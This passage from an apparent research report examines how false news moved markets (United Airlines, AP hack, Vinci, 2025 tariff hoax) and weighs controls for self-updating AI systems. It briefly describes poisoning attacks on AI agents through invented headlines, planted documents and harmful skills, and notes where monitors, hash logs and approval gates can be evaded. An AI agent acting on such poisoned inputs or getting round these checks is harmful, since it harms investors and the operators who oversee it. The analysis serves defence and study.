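| 8 September 2008 | Six-year-old story about United Airlines' bankruptcy | Share price down 76% | Closed down 11.2% |
| 23 April 2013 | Post about explosions at the White House | S&P 500 companies lost about $136 billion | Recovered once the hack was known |
| 22 November 2016 | Forged press release about Vinci's accounts | Share price down 18.28% | Closed down more than 4% |
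| 7 April 2025 | Report that the US might pause new tariffs | US shares gained, then lost, $2.4 trillion | S&P 500 closed down 0.2% |

The flash crash of 6 May 2010 makes a useful comparison. No false story began it, and investigators had detailed records of who traded.

### An old story about United Airlines

In December 2002, the Chicago Tribune reported that the parent company of United Airlines had filed for bankruptcy. On Sunday 7 September 2008, the article apparently reappeared, without a date, among the most viewed business stories on a Florida newspaper's website, where a Google News program found and indexed it. The next morning, an employee of a financial information company who was searching for recent bankruptcies mistook the story for a new one and, at about 10:53, sent a summary to Bloomberg's service for professional investors. *The Persistent Effects of a False News Shock*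 (Carvalho, Klagge and Moench, 2009) reconstructs this sequence from press reports.

The companies disagreed about who should have noticed that the story was old. According to NPR, the information company insisted that Google had dated it 8 September 2008, while a spokesman for the Tribune said its content was clearly from 2002. The article mentioned a United share price of 97 cents, but the shares were trading at about $12 that morning. A program that relied on the date attached to the article would have made the same mistake as the employee, but comparing the two prices would have revealed the error.

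United's share price began to fall steeply at about 10:57. Three minutes later it reached $3.00, 76 per cent below the previous close of $12.30. Bloomberg's own headline about the article appeared at 11:03, after the low. The price had climbed back to about $8 by the time Nasdaq halted trading at 11:07, although nobody had yet published a denial. Some traders evidently doubted the story or thought the shares had become too cheap.

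Bloomberg published United's denial at 11:16 and a correction at 11:29. Trading resumed at 12:30 with the price near $11.25, and the shares closed at $10.92.

Automation helped the story spread, since Google's program showed a six-year-old article to someone looking for recent news. Its part in the selling is less certain. Four minutes passed between the summary and the steep fall, long enough for people to read it and react. A study by Lei and Li, cited by Carvalho and colleagues, found that investors traded more often and on more markets that day, but that their trades were no larger than usual. This pattern fits automated selling, but people selling in a hurry could also have produced it.

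### Why the price stayed low after the correction

The shares closed 11.2 per cent down although everyone could by then have known that the story was false. To find out how long the effect lasted, Carvalho and colleagues estimated what the price would have been without the story. Their model was

R = c + β₁M + β₂A + β₃O + e

where R is United's return, M the return on the S&P 500 index of large US companies, A the return on an index of the world's airlines and O the return on crude oil, each after subtracting a risk-free interest rate. The constants c and β come from price data up to the last trading day before the story, and e is whatever the other prices can't explain. The model accounted for about 40 per cent of the variation in United's returns. By feeding in the actual values of M, A and O from 8 September onwards and setting e to zero, the researchers obtained a path for the price in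 the absence of the story.

The actual price averaged 19 per cent below this path over the rest of that week. It did not return to the path until 16 September, the seventh trading day counting the day of the story.

The evidence is stronger for the first three days than for the later ones. United's price typically moved by about 6 per cent a day for reasons outside the model. The typical size of the combined move grows with the square root of time, so a gap of about 13 per cent after five days would not be unusual. The price was more than two standard errors below the model's path until the close on 10 September. After that, ordinary moves in United's price could have produced the gap.

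Carvalho and colleagues looked for a reason but did not find one. The shares had not become harder to trade. The gap between buying and selling quotes was close to normal from the next day, and trading volume was, if anything, high. If investors had lost trust in news about United, the researchers would have expected unusually volatile prices with a tendency towards sharp falls, but neither appeared after the first day. They also considered United's financial ties to the bank JPMorgan Chase, since this was the week before the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed, but adding a measure of the health of US banks to the model barely changed the result.

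The false story about United also hurt other airlines. Shares in American, Continental, Delta and US Airways fell at the same time as United's, by 25.6 to 31.8 per cent at their lowest, and closed 2.5 to 5.3 per cent down. The five airlines together were worth $3.5 billion less at the low and over $500 million less at the close. The other four also took days to recover, so a problem at United alone probably does not explain the slow recovery, though a problem that affected all US airlines that week might.

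### The 2010 flash crash, which needed no false story

On 6 May 2010, US share prices fell and mostly recovered within about half an hour. The Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulate these markets, published a joint report on the crash. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes the report's account at length.

Investors were already nervous that afternoon. At 2:32 a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the shares it held. An E-mini is a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500. The company had set the program to sell at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of the price or how quickly the selling went.

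At first there were enough buyers. High-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and resell very quickly, bought some of the contracts, as did other intermediaries and longer-term investors. Others bought E-minis and sold the corresponding shares, which passed the selling pressure on to the stock market. But high-frequency traders don't want to keep what they buy, and they soon began selling to one another. According to the regulators' report, quoted in FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, they traded more than 27,000 contracts in about 15 seconds while adding only about 200 to their holdings.

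This trading kept volume high while the market was running out of buyers, and the selling program measured only volume. At 9 per cent of volume, 27,000 contracts traded meant the program would sell about 2,400 more, twelve times the number that the high-frequency traders had absorbed. The selling therefore fed back on itself, because other firms traded in response to it and the added volume made the program sell more.

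By 2:45:28, buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts remained, less than 1 per cent of the number at the start of the day. The program had sold about 35,000 contracts. An automatic safeguard at the exchange then paused E-mini trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price stabilised and began to recover.

Some individual shares kept falling because earlier falls had set off stop-loss orders and there were very few buyers. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities were made at prices at least 60 per cent away from their 2:40 levels. By 3:08 most prices were back to normal.

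High-frequency traders got much of the public blame. Kirilenko and colleagues tested this with records of every E-mini trade from 3 to 6 May, which identified the account on each side. They classified accounts by their trading on the first three days, then compared that with their trading during the crash. High-frequency traders' holdings responded to price changes as they had before, but those of slower intermediaries, which the researchers call market makers, responded differently. Together, the two groups never held more than 6,000 contracts net, less than a tenth of what the mutual fund company wanted to sell, so they could not have absorbed the sale even if they had all stayed in the market.

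Kirilenko and colleagues concluded in an earlier version of the paper that high-frequency traders did not trigger the crash but made prices more volatile. The two findings are compatible because these firms normally bought as prices rose and sold as prices fell, second by second, and the same trading can make a fall worse when there are few buyers.

Researchers still disagree about how aggressively the selling program traded. Nanex, a market data company, argued that the program never sent orders that would execute immediately, but waited for buyers to accept its price. A study by Menkveld and Yueshen found that half of its orders were market orders, which sell at once at whatever price is available. But nobody disputes that a program did the selling, and the account records provide much stronger evidence that automation was a cause here than in any of the crashes that began with false news.

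### The hacked Associated Press account

On 23 April 2013, hackers took over the Twitter account of the Associated Press news agency and posted that two explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. Because the account was genuine, a person or program that checked only the name of the source would have accepted the post. Users shared it about 4,000 times in less than five minutes, according to Privacy International's *False tweet sparks market crash via automated trading*.

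*Social Media, Financial Algorithms and the Hack Crash* (Karppi and Crawford, 2015) puts the S&P 500's loss in value at $136.5 billion. WatersTechnology's *Post ‘Hash Crash,’ Social Media Traders Experience Trust Issues* gives $121 billion and reports that oil prices and US government bond yields also fell. The Associated Press quickly announced that the post was a hoax, and prices recovered.

The market recovered much faster than United's stock had. The claim was easier to refute, since reporters work at the White House every day and could see that nothing had exploded. The fall was also spread over 500 companies, and nothing had happened to make any of them worth less.

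Press accounts usually blame programs that scan posts for words such as "explosions" and "White House" and sell when they find them. Such programs existed, and the explanation fits the speed of the fall. But Karppi and Crawford warn that this speed and the secrecy of the trading programs make it difficult to establish whether the post caused automated selling. Karppi told R&D World that it is almost impossible to know exactly what a particular financial program does, because the firm that owns it keeps it secret.

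Several chains of events would have produced the same price chart. Programs may have read the post and sold. People may have read it and sold, with programs then reacting to the falling price alone. Or both may have happened at once. Telling these apart would take order records that identify each account, like those for 2010, and information from the firms about what their programs read.

Karppi also argues that the crash was not a system failure, because the algorithms worked as their designers intended. The evidence doesn't establish this, because if outsiders can't see how the programs worked, they can't know whether the programs followed their design. It is easier to defend the weaker claim that a program built to sell on news of an attack can sell on a false report of one without malfunctioning. The same is true of the newer trading agents that Wang and Saxena deceived with invented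 headlines.

### A forged press release about Vinci

The best public record of how a false item entered a feed concerns the incident at Vinci, a French construction and infrastructure group. France's financial markets regulator, the AMF, produced the record when it investigated Bloomberg for publishing the item.

At 16:05 on 22 November 2016, Bloomberg's Paris office and other news agencies received an email that appeared to come from Vinci. The email said that an internal audit had uncovered large accounting irregularities, that Vinci had made a loss instead of a profit, and that it had dismissed its finance director. The forgers had copied the layout of a genuine release and named Vinci's real executives, auditors and spokesman. But the email came from an address at vinci.group, not the domain of Vinci's official website, and the mobile number it gave for the spokesman was false.

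Two journalists were the first to read the false press release about Vinci. They worked on the desk that turns press releases into instant headlines, and they began publishing at 16:06:04. AMF's *Décision n° 18 du 11 décembre 2019* (2019) concludes that they had checked nothing and could not have read all 590 words of the release. Vinci's share price fell by 18.28 per cent within eight minutes.

The journalists' computers had software that marked emails from trusted addresses in green and those from unregistered addresses in red, but it could not have helped. Bloomberg was still introducing it and had registered addresses for only eight of the 40 companies in France's main share index. Vinci was not among them, so a genuine Vinci release would also have been marked red. One of the journalists did not use the software at the time, and the other used it only for other purposes. Anyone who saw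 the warning could dismiss it with one click.

Bloomberg discovered the hoax because a journalist who used to cover Vinci remembered an earlier one. At 16:08 the journalist told two colleagues that somebody had sent Bloomberg a fake Vinci release in 2014, and then noticed that the new release used the wrong domain. Bloomberg stopped publishing the story and telephoned Vinci's spokesman, who denied it at 16:10. The first correction went out at 16:14.

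At 16:27 Bloomberg received another forged email, headed as an urgent statement that Vinci was the victim of disinformation. It denied that the finance director had lost his job, but also said that the culprits had misused information leaked from Vinci's offices, which suggested that part of the story might be true. Vinci did not post its real denial on its website until 17:02.

According to the AMF, the exchange automatically halted trading in the shares three times, twice during the fall and once during the recovery. The shares still closed more than 4 per cent down. Nobody has separated the lasting effect of the forgery from other possible reasons for that day's fall, although Carvalho and colleagues tried to do this for United.

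The AMF fined Bloomberg €5 million over the story in 2019, and an appeal court reduced this to €3 million in 2021. France's highest court for such cases upheld the lower fine in 2024 (*Freedom of the press and the protection of financial markets*). Bloomberg was liable because it should have known that the release was false, even though it had not profited from the story or meant to deceive anyone. It is still unclear how that standard would apply to a company that lets software write its headlines.

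In a letter supporting Bloomberg, the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press (RCFP, 2021) pointed out that the regulator had acted only against Bloomberg, although other news organisations had repeated parts of the story. The committee added that Bloomberg was the first to reveal the forgery and that nobody ever identified the forgers.

The evidence that automated trading caused this crash is weak. People made every decision to publish, and the case against Bloomberg did not depend on who sold the shares. Programs that read Bloomberg's headlines may well have sold first, but the shares could have fallen 18 per cent in eight minutes without them.

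### A tariff pause that nobody had announced

Share prices had been falling for days in April 2025 after President Trump imposed tariffs on most countries. At about 8:30 a.m. on 7 April, a Fox News presenter asked Trump's economic adviser Kevin Hassett whether there might be a 90-day pause. Hassett replied that "the president is going to decide what the president's going to decide". More than an hour and a half later, a headline was circulating that Trump was considering a pause for every country except China.

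The earliest known post on X came at 10:11 from a small account called Hammer Capital, according to Czopek (2025) in *Trump official didn’t confirm a tariff pause*. Two minutes later, the same words were posted by Walter Bloomberg, an account with 850,000 followers and no connection to Bloomberg News. Presenters on the business channel CNBC were soon discussing the claim, and the channel then put it on screen. Reuters published a story that cited CNBC. Benzinga, a financial news service, also carried the headline and later blamed posts on X, according to 404 Media's *'Benzinga' News Service That Falsely Reported a Possible 90-Day Break in Tariffs*.

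Reuters relied on CNBC's report, and neither had confirmed the claim with the White House, although the coverage looked like several sources confirming one another. A system that judged the claim by counting outlets would have rated it more likely to be true each time another outlet repeated it.

US shares gained about $2.4 trillion in value and lost it again within minutes on a false report that Trump was pausing tariffs. NPR's *How a false X post about pausing tariffs* (2025) places the swing between 10:08 and 10:18, citing Dow Jones Market Data. The White House called the report "fake news", a denial that CNBC broadcast at 10:33, and Reuters withdrew its story. By the end of the day the S&P 500 was down 0.2 per cent and the Nasdaq was up 0.1 per cent, according to Axios' *Markets lurch on false Trump tariff pause report* (2025). Those figures can't show whether the false report had any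 lasting effect, because other tariff news moved prices throughout the day.

Nobody has traced where the headline began. Prices began to rise at 10:09, two minutes before the first known post. Hammer Capital's owner said that trading desks had been sending the headline around since then. But NBC News found that the owner had earlier described the post as a reaction to CNBC and Reuters. The Reuters headline came nine minutes after the post. The owner also said publicly that they had traded on the swing.

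The rise in prices then helped the headline spread. The people behind the Walter Bloomberg account told The Wall Street Journal that they found the claim in another post and judged it credible "given the market movement". CNBC also mentioned the claim while trying to explain the rise. Each treated the market's reaction as evidence for the story, and each repetition gave traders another reason to buy. The same feedback occurs between firms' automated systems, but here it also passed through people.

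News reports blamed software for the speed of the rise. NBC News wrote that many investors use programs that read headlines for signals to buy or sell. Wealth Professional's *Fake headline sends Wall Street into US$2.4 trillion whiplash* cites The Wall Street Journal for the claim that misleading headlines triggered high-frequency trading. Neither article supports this with trading records. The early rise is also evidence against the simplest explanation, that programs read a post on X and started buying. They may have read the headline elsewhere or reacted to the price.

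Two days later Trump announced a 90-day tariff pause for most countries, excluding China. A trading program that had bought on the false report and held its position would eventually have benefited. If a program had responded to the hoax by adding a rule to ignore reports of a pause, it would have ignored the real announcement too.

### How far the lessons apply to self-changing systems

The systems whose workings are known followed fixed rules. The mutual fund company's program sold at 9 per cent of trading volume throughout, the stop-loss orders had set prices, and the exchanges' safeguards had limits that people had chosen in advance. The programs that traded in 2013 and 2025 are unknown, and some may have adjusted themselves, but there is no evidence that they did. The incidents therefore show how a false item gets into a feed and is accepted, but not what happens in the later steps of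 an update loop.

The first published denial came about 23 minutes after the summary of the United story, 8 minutes after Bloomberg's first Vinci headline and 22 minutes after the first known post about tariffs. A system that rebuilt its settings every five minutes, as Cloudflare's bot filter did, could have acted on all three stories before anyone denied them, while one that waited an hour before using a story would have had the denial in each case.

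An hour might not be enough for other kinds of false news. United, Vinci and the White House all had press officers, and sudden price moves made it obvious that something was wrong. There might be no organisation with a reason to deny a false report about a new kind of cyberattack, and a slightly stricter security filter would not attract attention as a crash does. The second Vinci email also shows that attackers can forge a denial. If a loop reversed a rule whenever a denial arrived, attackers could use forged denials to remove good rules.

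United's shares rose from $3 to about $8 before anyone denied the false news, because traders could profit by buying them cheaply. Even with this buying and a full correction of the news, the price apparently took days to recover. A bad rule in a self-updating AI system has no such traders to correct it.

Retraining on market data could make the effects of a crash last even longer. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, many share prices reflected a shortage of buyers rather than what investors thought the shares were worth. A system that learned from that day's trades without excluding those prices would carry the error into its later decisions, even though the market had recovered within the hour.

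These incidents became famous because prices moved, so they can't show how often automated news readers accept false stories. When programs read a false story and ignore it, prices don't move and there is usually nothing to investigate.

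## Checks on sources, changes and actions

An operator can control an update loop by checking where an item came from, testing the setting the system proposes, or limiting how much the system may do in response to one item. Most of these controls take time, and researchers have measured only a few of them.

### What a filter can learn from the text

The simplest check on a source is a filter that flags or passes each item. A filter that uses only the text must treat identical texts the same way. Suppose a forger writes that investigators arrested a chief executive this morning, and a reporter writes the same sentence on a day when it is true. The filter will either flag both or pass both.

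The same problem arises whenever a forgery and a true report look alike in every feature the filter uses, even if their wording differs. Wang and Saxena argue that the filter can then catch more fakes only by wrongly flagging more genuine news at a similar rate.

This is a claim about how much real and false news overlap, not a mathematical proof, and it covers only well-made fakes. A filter can still catch clumsy fakes. It can also catch planted commands, which the published filters that Wang and Saxena discuss are meant to do. The argument also doesn't hold if the check uses information from outside the text, such as the sender's address in the Vinci case or the current share price in the United case.

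### Why most flags would be wrong

Even a good filter would mostly flag genuine news, because fakes are rare. Suppose one item in 1,000 is fake, and the filter catches 90 per cent of fakes but wrongly flags 5 per cent of real items. Out of 1,000 items, it would flag an average of 0.9 fakes and about 50 real items, so fewer than 2 per cent of the flagged items would be fake.

In general, if π is the share of items that are fake, t the share of fakes that the filter catches and f the share of real items that it wrongly flags, the share of flags that are correct is

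tπ/(tπ + f(1 − π))

which is 1.8 per cent in this example. For half the flags to be correct, f would have to fall from 5 per cent to 0.09 per cent.

The filter is still useful, because a flagged item is about 18 times as likely to be fake as an average one. That is a good reason to wait or ask a person, but not to delete the item. The amount of checking depends on volume. A bank that follows 165 regulatory events a day would get about eight flags, which one employee could check, while a trading firm that reads 100,000 headlines a day would get about 5,100.

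If the filter reacts to urgency, most of the items it wrongly flags will be breaking news, for which a delay does the most harm. Wang and Saxena therefore want researchers to compare defences at the same rate of false alarms on realistic news. They have written software for such comparisons but have not yet used it to test new defences.

### Signed official channels

A digital signature is a code that an issuer computes from a document with a secret key. Anyone can check it with the matching public key, and the check fails if even one character of the document has changed. Wang and Saxena suggest that agents could act only on claims that an issuer has confirmed in this way or through an official register. Their example is a filing number in EDGAR, the US Securities and Exchange Commission's database of company filings.

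Such a rule would have stopped the forged Vinci release, but a signature shows who issued a statement, not whether it is true. A company can sign a false statement, and anyone who steals its key can sign anything, just as hackers posted from the Associated Press's real account.

Official registers can also contain false information. In May 2015, a filing on EDGAR announced a takeover bid for the cosmetics company Avon by an investment firm that did not exist, and Avon's shares jumped by about 20 per cent before the hoax was discovered. The filing and its number were both in the official database, so a system also has to check whether whoever made the filing is in a position to know, for example by waiting for Avon to confirm the bid.

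The main drawback is that the system misses or delays true news. First reports of an arrest or a cyberattack usually come from witnesses or journalists, who have no official filing to cite. Wang and Saxena say that the infrastructure for confirmed claims does not exist yet. Legislation comes closest to having it, because governments publish laws in official journals, so regulation trackers could adopt the control first. The control suits threat reports less well and hardly suits public sentiment, which has no issuer. Wang and Saxena propose the control but have not measured its effects.

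### Agreement between independent sources

A system can also wait until several sources report the same thing, but this helps only if each found it out independently. Suppose the odds that a chief executive has been arrested are 1 to 100 before any report, and a report of the arrest is ten times as likely if the arrest happened as if it didn't. Each independent report multiplies the odds by ten. One report gives odds of 1 to 10, or a 9 per cent chance that the arrest is real. Two reports raise the chance to 50 per cent, and three raise it to 91 per cent.

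Five independent reports would raise the chance that the arrest happened to 99.9 per cent. If all five outlets copied one source, they count as one report, and the chance is still 9 per cent. A program that counted outlets would mistake the copies for independent reports, as it would have with the false tariff headline.

To count independent sources correctly, the system has to trace each report back to its origin. It can use named sources, shared wording and the order of publication, but outlets do not always say where a story came from. An attacker can also post the same claim through several accounts in different words. Wang and Saxena likewise argue that the independence of sources matters, rather than their number.

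Checking whether separate feeds agree has only been proposed. The closest measured result comes from the aggregator that cut the success rate of false news to 9 per cent, but its analysts all read the same feed.

A trader who waits for a second source loses most of the value of the news, but much less is lost by waiting when the result is a rule that will last for months. A system also needs a procedure for when the second source does not answer. Akhtyamov simulated a lending pipeline that needed evidence from several outside services, and in 15.6 per cent of cases too few services replied to reach a sound decision. A version that ignored missing replies still decided 55 per cent of those cases, when it should have passed them to a person.

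### Tests and approvals before a change

Checking the change itself can stop a bad setting even when the source looked sound. Akhtyamov's admission gate and Noor and Jiang's broadness check both worked fairly well in experiments, but neither was tested on a live system or against an attacker who knew how it worked.

Human approval adds judgement that these tests lack, but it takes longer. Akhtyamov compared the gated automatic system with an engineer who installed the right rule 2,000 cases after the law changed. The table shows how many more errors each made over 3,450 cases than a system that had the right rule from the start.

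| Change in the law | Automatic, with gate | Engineer, 2,000 cases late |
|---|---|---|
| Higher ownership threshold | 82 | 295 |
| Some types of match no longer count | 236 | 455 |
| Threshold applies to the effective stake | 228 | 293 |
| The same, with the most complex ownership chains | 500 | 408 |

The engineer did better only in the last case, where the gate often rejected the correct repair. The comparison favours the automatic system because the simulation allows no time for a person to write the new rule, which the gate needs before it can relabel its past cases. Akhtyamov also assumed the 2,000-case delay instead of measuring one. The figures show how quickly errors accumulate while a correct change waits, as they did at the lender whose new identity-check policy sat unapproved.

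An operator can combine several checks. *KYA* (Quadri, 2026) describes free software that governs AI agents and can receive recommended changes to its risk settings from an outside supplier. Each recommendation must carry a valid signature from a known key, must not have expired, and must not make a customer's setting looser than the supplier's default. The customer must then approve the change, unless they have listed that setting for automatic changes.

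Quadri tested these four checks on 1,200 unacceptable recommendations, and the checks stopped all of them. Each recommendation broke one rule, for example by having a forged signature or a date in the past. Quadri acknowledges that the test shows the checks work as written, but not that they would withstand an attacker.

The ban on loosening limits the harm from a stolen key, because the thief can only make the system stricter. Quadri accepts that the thief could still block legitimate work. This is a serious gap for self-changing defences, because over-refusal was the harm attackers caused most easily in the experiments by Noor and Jiang and by Choi and colleagues. The ban can also block correct changes. In Akhtyamov's simulation, all three changes in the law called for a looser check, so a system that defaulted to the old rule could not have adopted any of the repairs.

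### Records that reveal an altered setting

An operator can't undo or investigate a change without a reliable record of it. A hash is a short code that software computes from a text, and in practice any edit to the text produces a different code. In a hash chain, the code for each record also depends on the one before:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ eᵢ)

Here eᵢ is the new record, hᵢ₋₁ is the previous record's code, ‖ joins the two, and H is the hash function. If someone edits or removes an old record, the codes after it no longer match.

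Akhtyamov's system writes such a record before each change takes effect, and it also records the changes it rejects. All 540 logs from the experiments, with 43,814 records, passed verification. Nobody had tried to tamper with them, so this shows only that the software wrote the chain correctly. Anyone who controls the whole log could rewrite it from the altered record onwards, or cut off the most recent entries, unless someone else keeps a copy of the latest code.

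Quadri makes the log harder to rewrite by adding a secret key to the calculation. But the operator holds the key, so the log gives a regulator less protection against a dishonest operator than it gives the operator against outsiders. Quadri leaves verification by several parties to future work. The slowdown seems small. With 20 programs writing at once, the software handled about 1,800 operations a second and kept every chain intact.

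The same method can detect an unapproved setting. Quadri's software computes a hash from 18 parts of an agent's configuration, including its instructions, tools and choice of model, and compares it with the hash of the approved version. This would detect a one-line edit to the instructions but not a document planted in the collection that the agent searches, because the collection is outside those 18 parts. It would also miss a bad rule that went through the normal approval process, because the rule's record would be valid.

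### Staged rollout

A staged rollout releases a change to a few machines or users first and expands it only if nothing breaks. The practice is widely used, and Cloudflare and CrowdStrike extended it after their outages. The evidence that it works is more about crashes than about wrong rules.

The first stage of a rollout can easily miss rare harm if it is small. Suppose a new rule wrongly blocks one customer in 1,000, and the first stage covers 1,000 customers. The chance that it blocks none of them is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 37 per cent. If only one blocked customer in ten complains, the chance that the operator hears nothing is about 90 per cent. A larger or longer first stage would catch more harm, but a larger one would expose more people to a bad rule and a longer one would delay a good rule for everyone else. If an urgent security fix goes to 1 per cent of users for one day and 10 per cent for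 the next, the other 90 per cent get it two days late.

The operator can reduce this problem by measuring refusals instead of waiting for complaints. Uber's shadow mode reveals wrongful refusals before they affect anyone.

### Expiry dates and rollback

An expiry date makes a rule temporary. If a false threat report makes a filter stricter for seven days, the harm ends after a week even if nobody discovers the mistake. Most other controls work only if someone or something recognises the error.

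The drawback is that good rules expire too. Sangfor's guardrail needed 15 updates in two months. A firm that added rules at that rate would have about 90 after a year. If each expired after 30 days, staff would have to review three a day. The firm could let the system renew rules itself, but only on new evidence. Otherwise, a stricter filter would block more messages, and the system would count those as signs of an attack and keep renewing the rule indefinitely.

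An expiry date on a message gives much less protection. Quadri's software checks the date when it stores a recommendation, which stops an attacker from resending an old one but does not end a setting that the customer has already applied. None of the experiments on self-changing defences tested expiry dates for rules, so their benefit is only inferred so far.

Rollback restores an earlier setting. If the setting is text, the operator can simply write the old version back. Akhtyamov warns that this restores the instructions but not necessarily the behaviour. If another company hosts the model, it may have changed the model in the meantime. A tool may also return different data. Akhtyamov recommends fixing the model version, recording what the tools returned, and regularly running the same test prompts to detect such changes.

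A rollback also has to remove whatever the system derived from the bad rule. In the SkillJack experiments, deleting the original records left most of the harmful skills in use. The operator therefore needs a record of which rules, memories and training examples each item contributed to, and few designs in the literature keep one.

### Limits on what one item can do

A system that can't tell whether a news item is true can still limit how far it acts on it. In Wang and Saxena's replay of two months of trading, the agent committed about $16,000, or 80 per cent of its available money, in response to each false item that pushed it to buy. They propose requiring stronger evidence for larger trades and capping the share of its funds that an agent can commit because of a single unverified item. A 5 per cent cap would have reduced the $16,000 to $1,000.

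The limit also applies to true news, so the agent would earn less from a real event. An attacker could get around it by sending 16 different false items, unless the limit covers all unverified items together.

The same idea works for a system that changes its own settings. In the earlier example of an alarm score, one false item raised the score from 0.2 to 0.6, past the 0.55 threshold for starting a strict mode. If each unverified item could add at most 0.1, the attacker would need four. If all unverified items together could add at most 0.1, the score would stop at 0.3 and they could not start the strict mode on their own. But then the strict mode would not start in a real emergency either until someone confirmed the emergency. A compromise is to let unverified items trigger only mild, reversible steps, such as sending more cases to a person.

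Wang and Saxena expect operators to adopt action limits before most other defences because the limits require few changes to existing software, but they have not measured how well the limits work. The closest evidence comes from Yan and colleagues, whose fixed-step agent accepted the same fake stories as a freer one but staked much less on them.

Limits on each system don't necessarily limit their combined effect. De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues prove this with a simple lending example. Several agents each lower an applicant's score when the applicant's records are thin, and each passes a check that it treats equal scores equally. If two groups are equally creditworthy but one has thinner records, all the agents will approve fewer of that group's members, even though none has broken its own rule.

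They propose to monitor all the agents together and reduce their authority when their behaviour drifts. One candidate measure is

M₂ = 1 − D/ln 2

where D is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the expected and observed mix of decisions. It is 0 when the two match and ln 2 when they have nothing in common, so M₂ runs from 1 down to 0. The measure moves surprisingly little. If agents that should approve 60 per cent of applicants approve only 40 per cent, M₂ falls from 1 to just 0.97. An operator would have to set the alarm very close to 1, where ordinary variation could also set it off.

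In a simulation, a monitor of this kind gave an earlier warning than one that waited for a prohibited outcome. De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues built the scenario to demonstrate this, so it shows only that an earlier warning is possible. They say a real trial would have to measure drawbacks such as wrongly restricted agents, delays and lost business.

### Trading halts

Financial markets already have limits that don't depend on whether any news is true. US exchanges stop all share trading for 15 minutes when the S&P 500 falls 7 per cent below the previous day's close, and again at 13 per cent. At 20 per cent, they close for the day. Since the 2010 flash crash, they have also set a moving price band for each share, and they pause trading in that share for five minutes if its price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds.

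Halts have been used for longer than any other control here, but their effect is hard to judge because nobody can observe what would have happened without them. Prices began to recover after the five-second pause in 2010, while Vinci's shares fell 18 per cent despite two halts on the way down.

A badly chosen trading halt may speed up a fall in prices. In January 2016 China introduced a rule that paused trading for 15 minutes if the market fell 5 per cent and closed it for the day if it fell 7 per cent. The market reached both limits on two of the first four trading days, and the regulator then suspended the rule. Many observers thought investors had rushed to sell before trading stopped, although share prices were already under pressure for other reasons.

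An update loop could halt all automatic changes when the system proposes unusually many of them or starts refusing far more requests than normal. The halt would help only if a person used the pause to investigate. An attacker who could trigger it could also stop a security filter from updating just before a real attack.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The AI Act has two provisions that matter especially for systems that change after release. Both apply only to high-risk systems, such as those used for credit scoring. Article 15(4) requires these systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its environment, and mentions backup and fail-safe plans as ways to achieve this (2024 wording, as reproduced on the unofficial site artificialintelligenceact.eu).

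Article 15 also requires developers of systems that continue to learn to eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. This clearly covers a lender whose model retrains on its own past refusals. It is less clear whether the duty covers an error that is not a bias, or a feedback loop that passes through other firms' systems. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, find legal shortcomings in Article 15 and say that researchers had previously paid it little attention.

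Under Article 43(4), a high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment, the check that it meets the Act's requirements, after any "substantial modification". The European Commission's *Article 43* page, whose text predates the 2026 amendment, also gives an exception for systems that continue to learn. Changes that the provider planned at the first assessment and described in the technical documentation do not count as substantial. The European Commission's *Recital 128*, an explanatory passage of the Act, adds that the provider must also have assessed those changes.

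A provider can't know next month's news in advance, so it can't list every change a feed will cause. Akhtyamov proposes documenting the range of possible edits and the gate that admits them, so that every reachable version is known beforehand. This is a reasonable reading of the article, but no supervisor has reviewed it. A system that lets a language model write any rule would be much harder to fit under the exception.

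The exception also involves less outside control than it seems. Providers of credit-scoring systems carry out the conformity assessment themselves, without an independent body. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from CERRE, a Brussels think tank with companies among its members, points out that providers can choose how broadly to define the first assessment. A broader definition exempts more later changes.

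CERRE also describes how a permitted update can cause harm elsewhere. In its hypothetical example, a hospital uses one AI system to estimate the risk of surgery and another to watch patients afterwards, with alarm thresholds that depend on the first system's estimate. A planned update makes the estimates more accurate for elderly patients. The second system was built around the old estimates, so its alarms may become less reliable, although nobody has changed it and neither system has undergone a substantial modification. In June 2026 the Commission was still preparing guidelines on what counts as a substantial modification.

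The 2026 amendment delays the high-risk duties, including Article 15 (Council of the European Union, 2026). It does not delay the section that contains Article 43, but that article has little practical effect on credit scoring before December 2027, because the amendment also delays the rules that define which systems are high-risk.

### Medical devices and algorithmic trading

US law regulates planned changes to medical devices more strictly. Section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which Congress added in 2022, lets a manufacturer submit a "predetermined change control plan" to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Once the agency has authorised it, the manufacturer can make the changes in the plan without a new application. Under the FDA's guidance for AI devices, a plan should describe each change, explain how the manufacturer will develop and test it, and assess its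 risks.

An outside authority therefore reviews the plan before the first change, unlike in the EU's procedure for credit scoring. The plan has to be specific enough for the agency to judge, so the procedure suits retraining on more scans of the same kind better than responding to unforeseen news. A change outside the plan may need a new application.

Trading rules concentrate on actions. In the United States, the Securities and Exchange Commission's Rule 15c3-5 requires brokers to block orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits or that look like mistakes, before the orders reach an exchange. The EU's Delegated Regulation 2017/589 requires firms that trade by algorithm to limit the price, value and volume of orders and to be able to cancel all outstanding orders at once. Someone chosen by senior management must also authorise each new algorithm and each substantial update.

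The EU's authorisation rule would be hard to reconcile with a trading system that substantially rewrites itself whenever news arrives. The order limits apply whatever made the program trade, so they cover AI agents as well as older algorithms. But they are applied to each firm's or customer's orders separately. A $16,000 sale by a small investor's agent would easily fall within the limits, as would the same sale by each of a thousand other agents that had read the same false headline.

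### The gap in US bank guidance

On 17 April 2026 the three main US bank regulators replaced their guidance on model risk, the risk of losses from relying on a faulty or misused model. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". It also excludes simple rule-based software with no statistical or economic theory behind it. A language model that writes lending rules and the simple program that applies them could therefore both fall outside the guidance.

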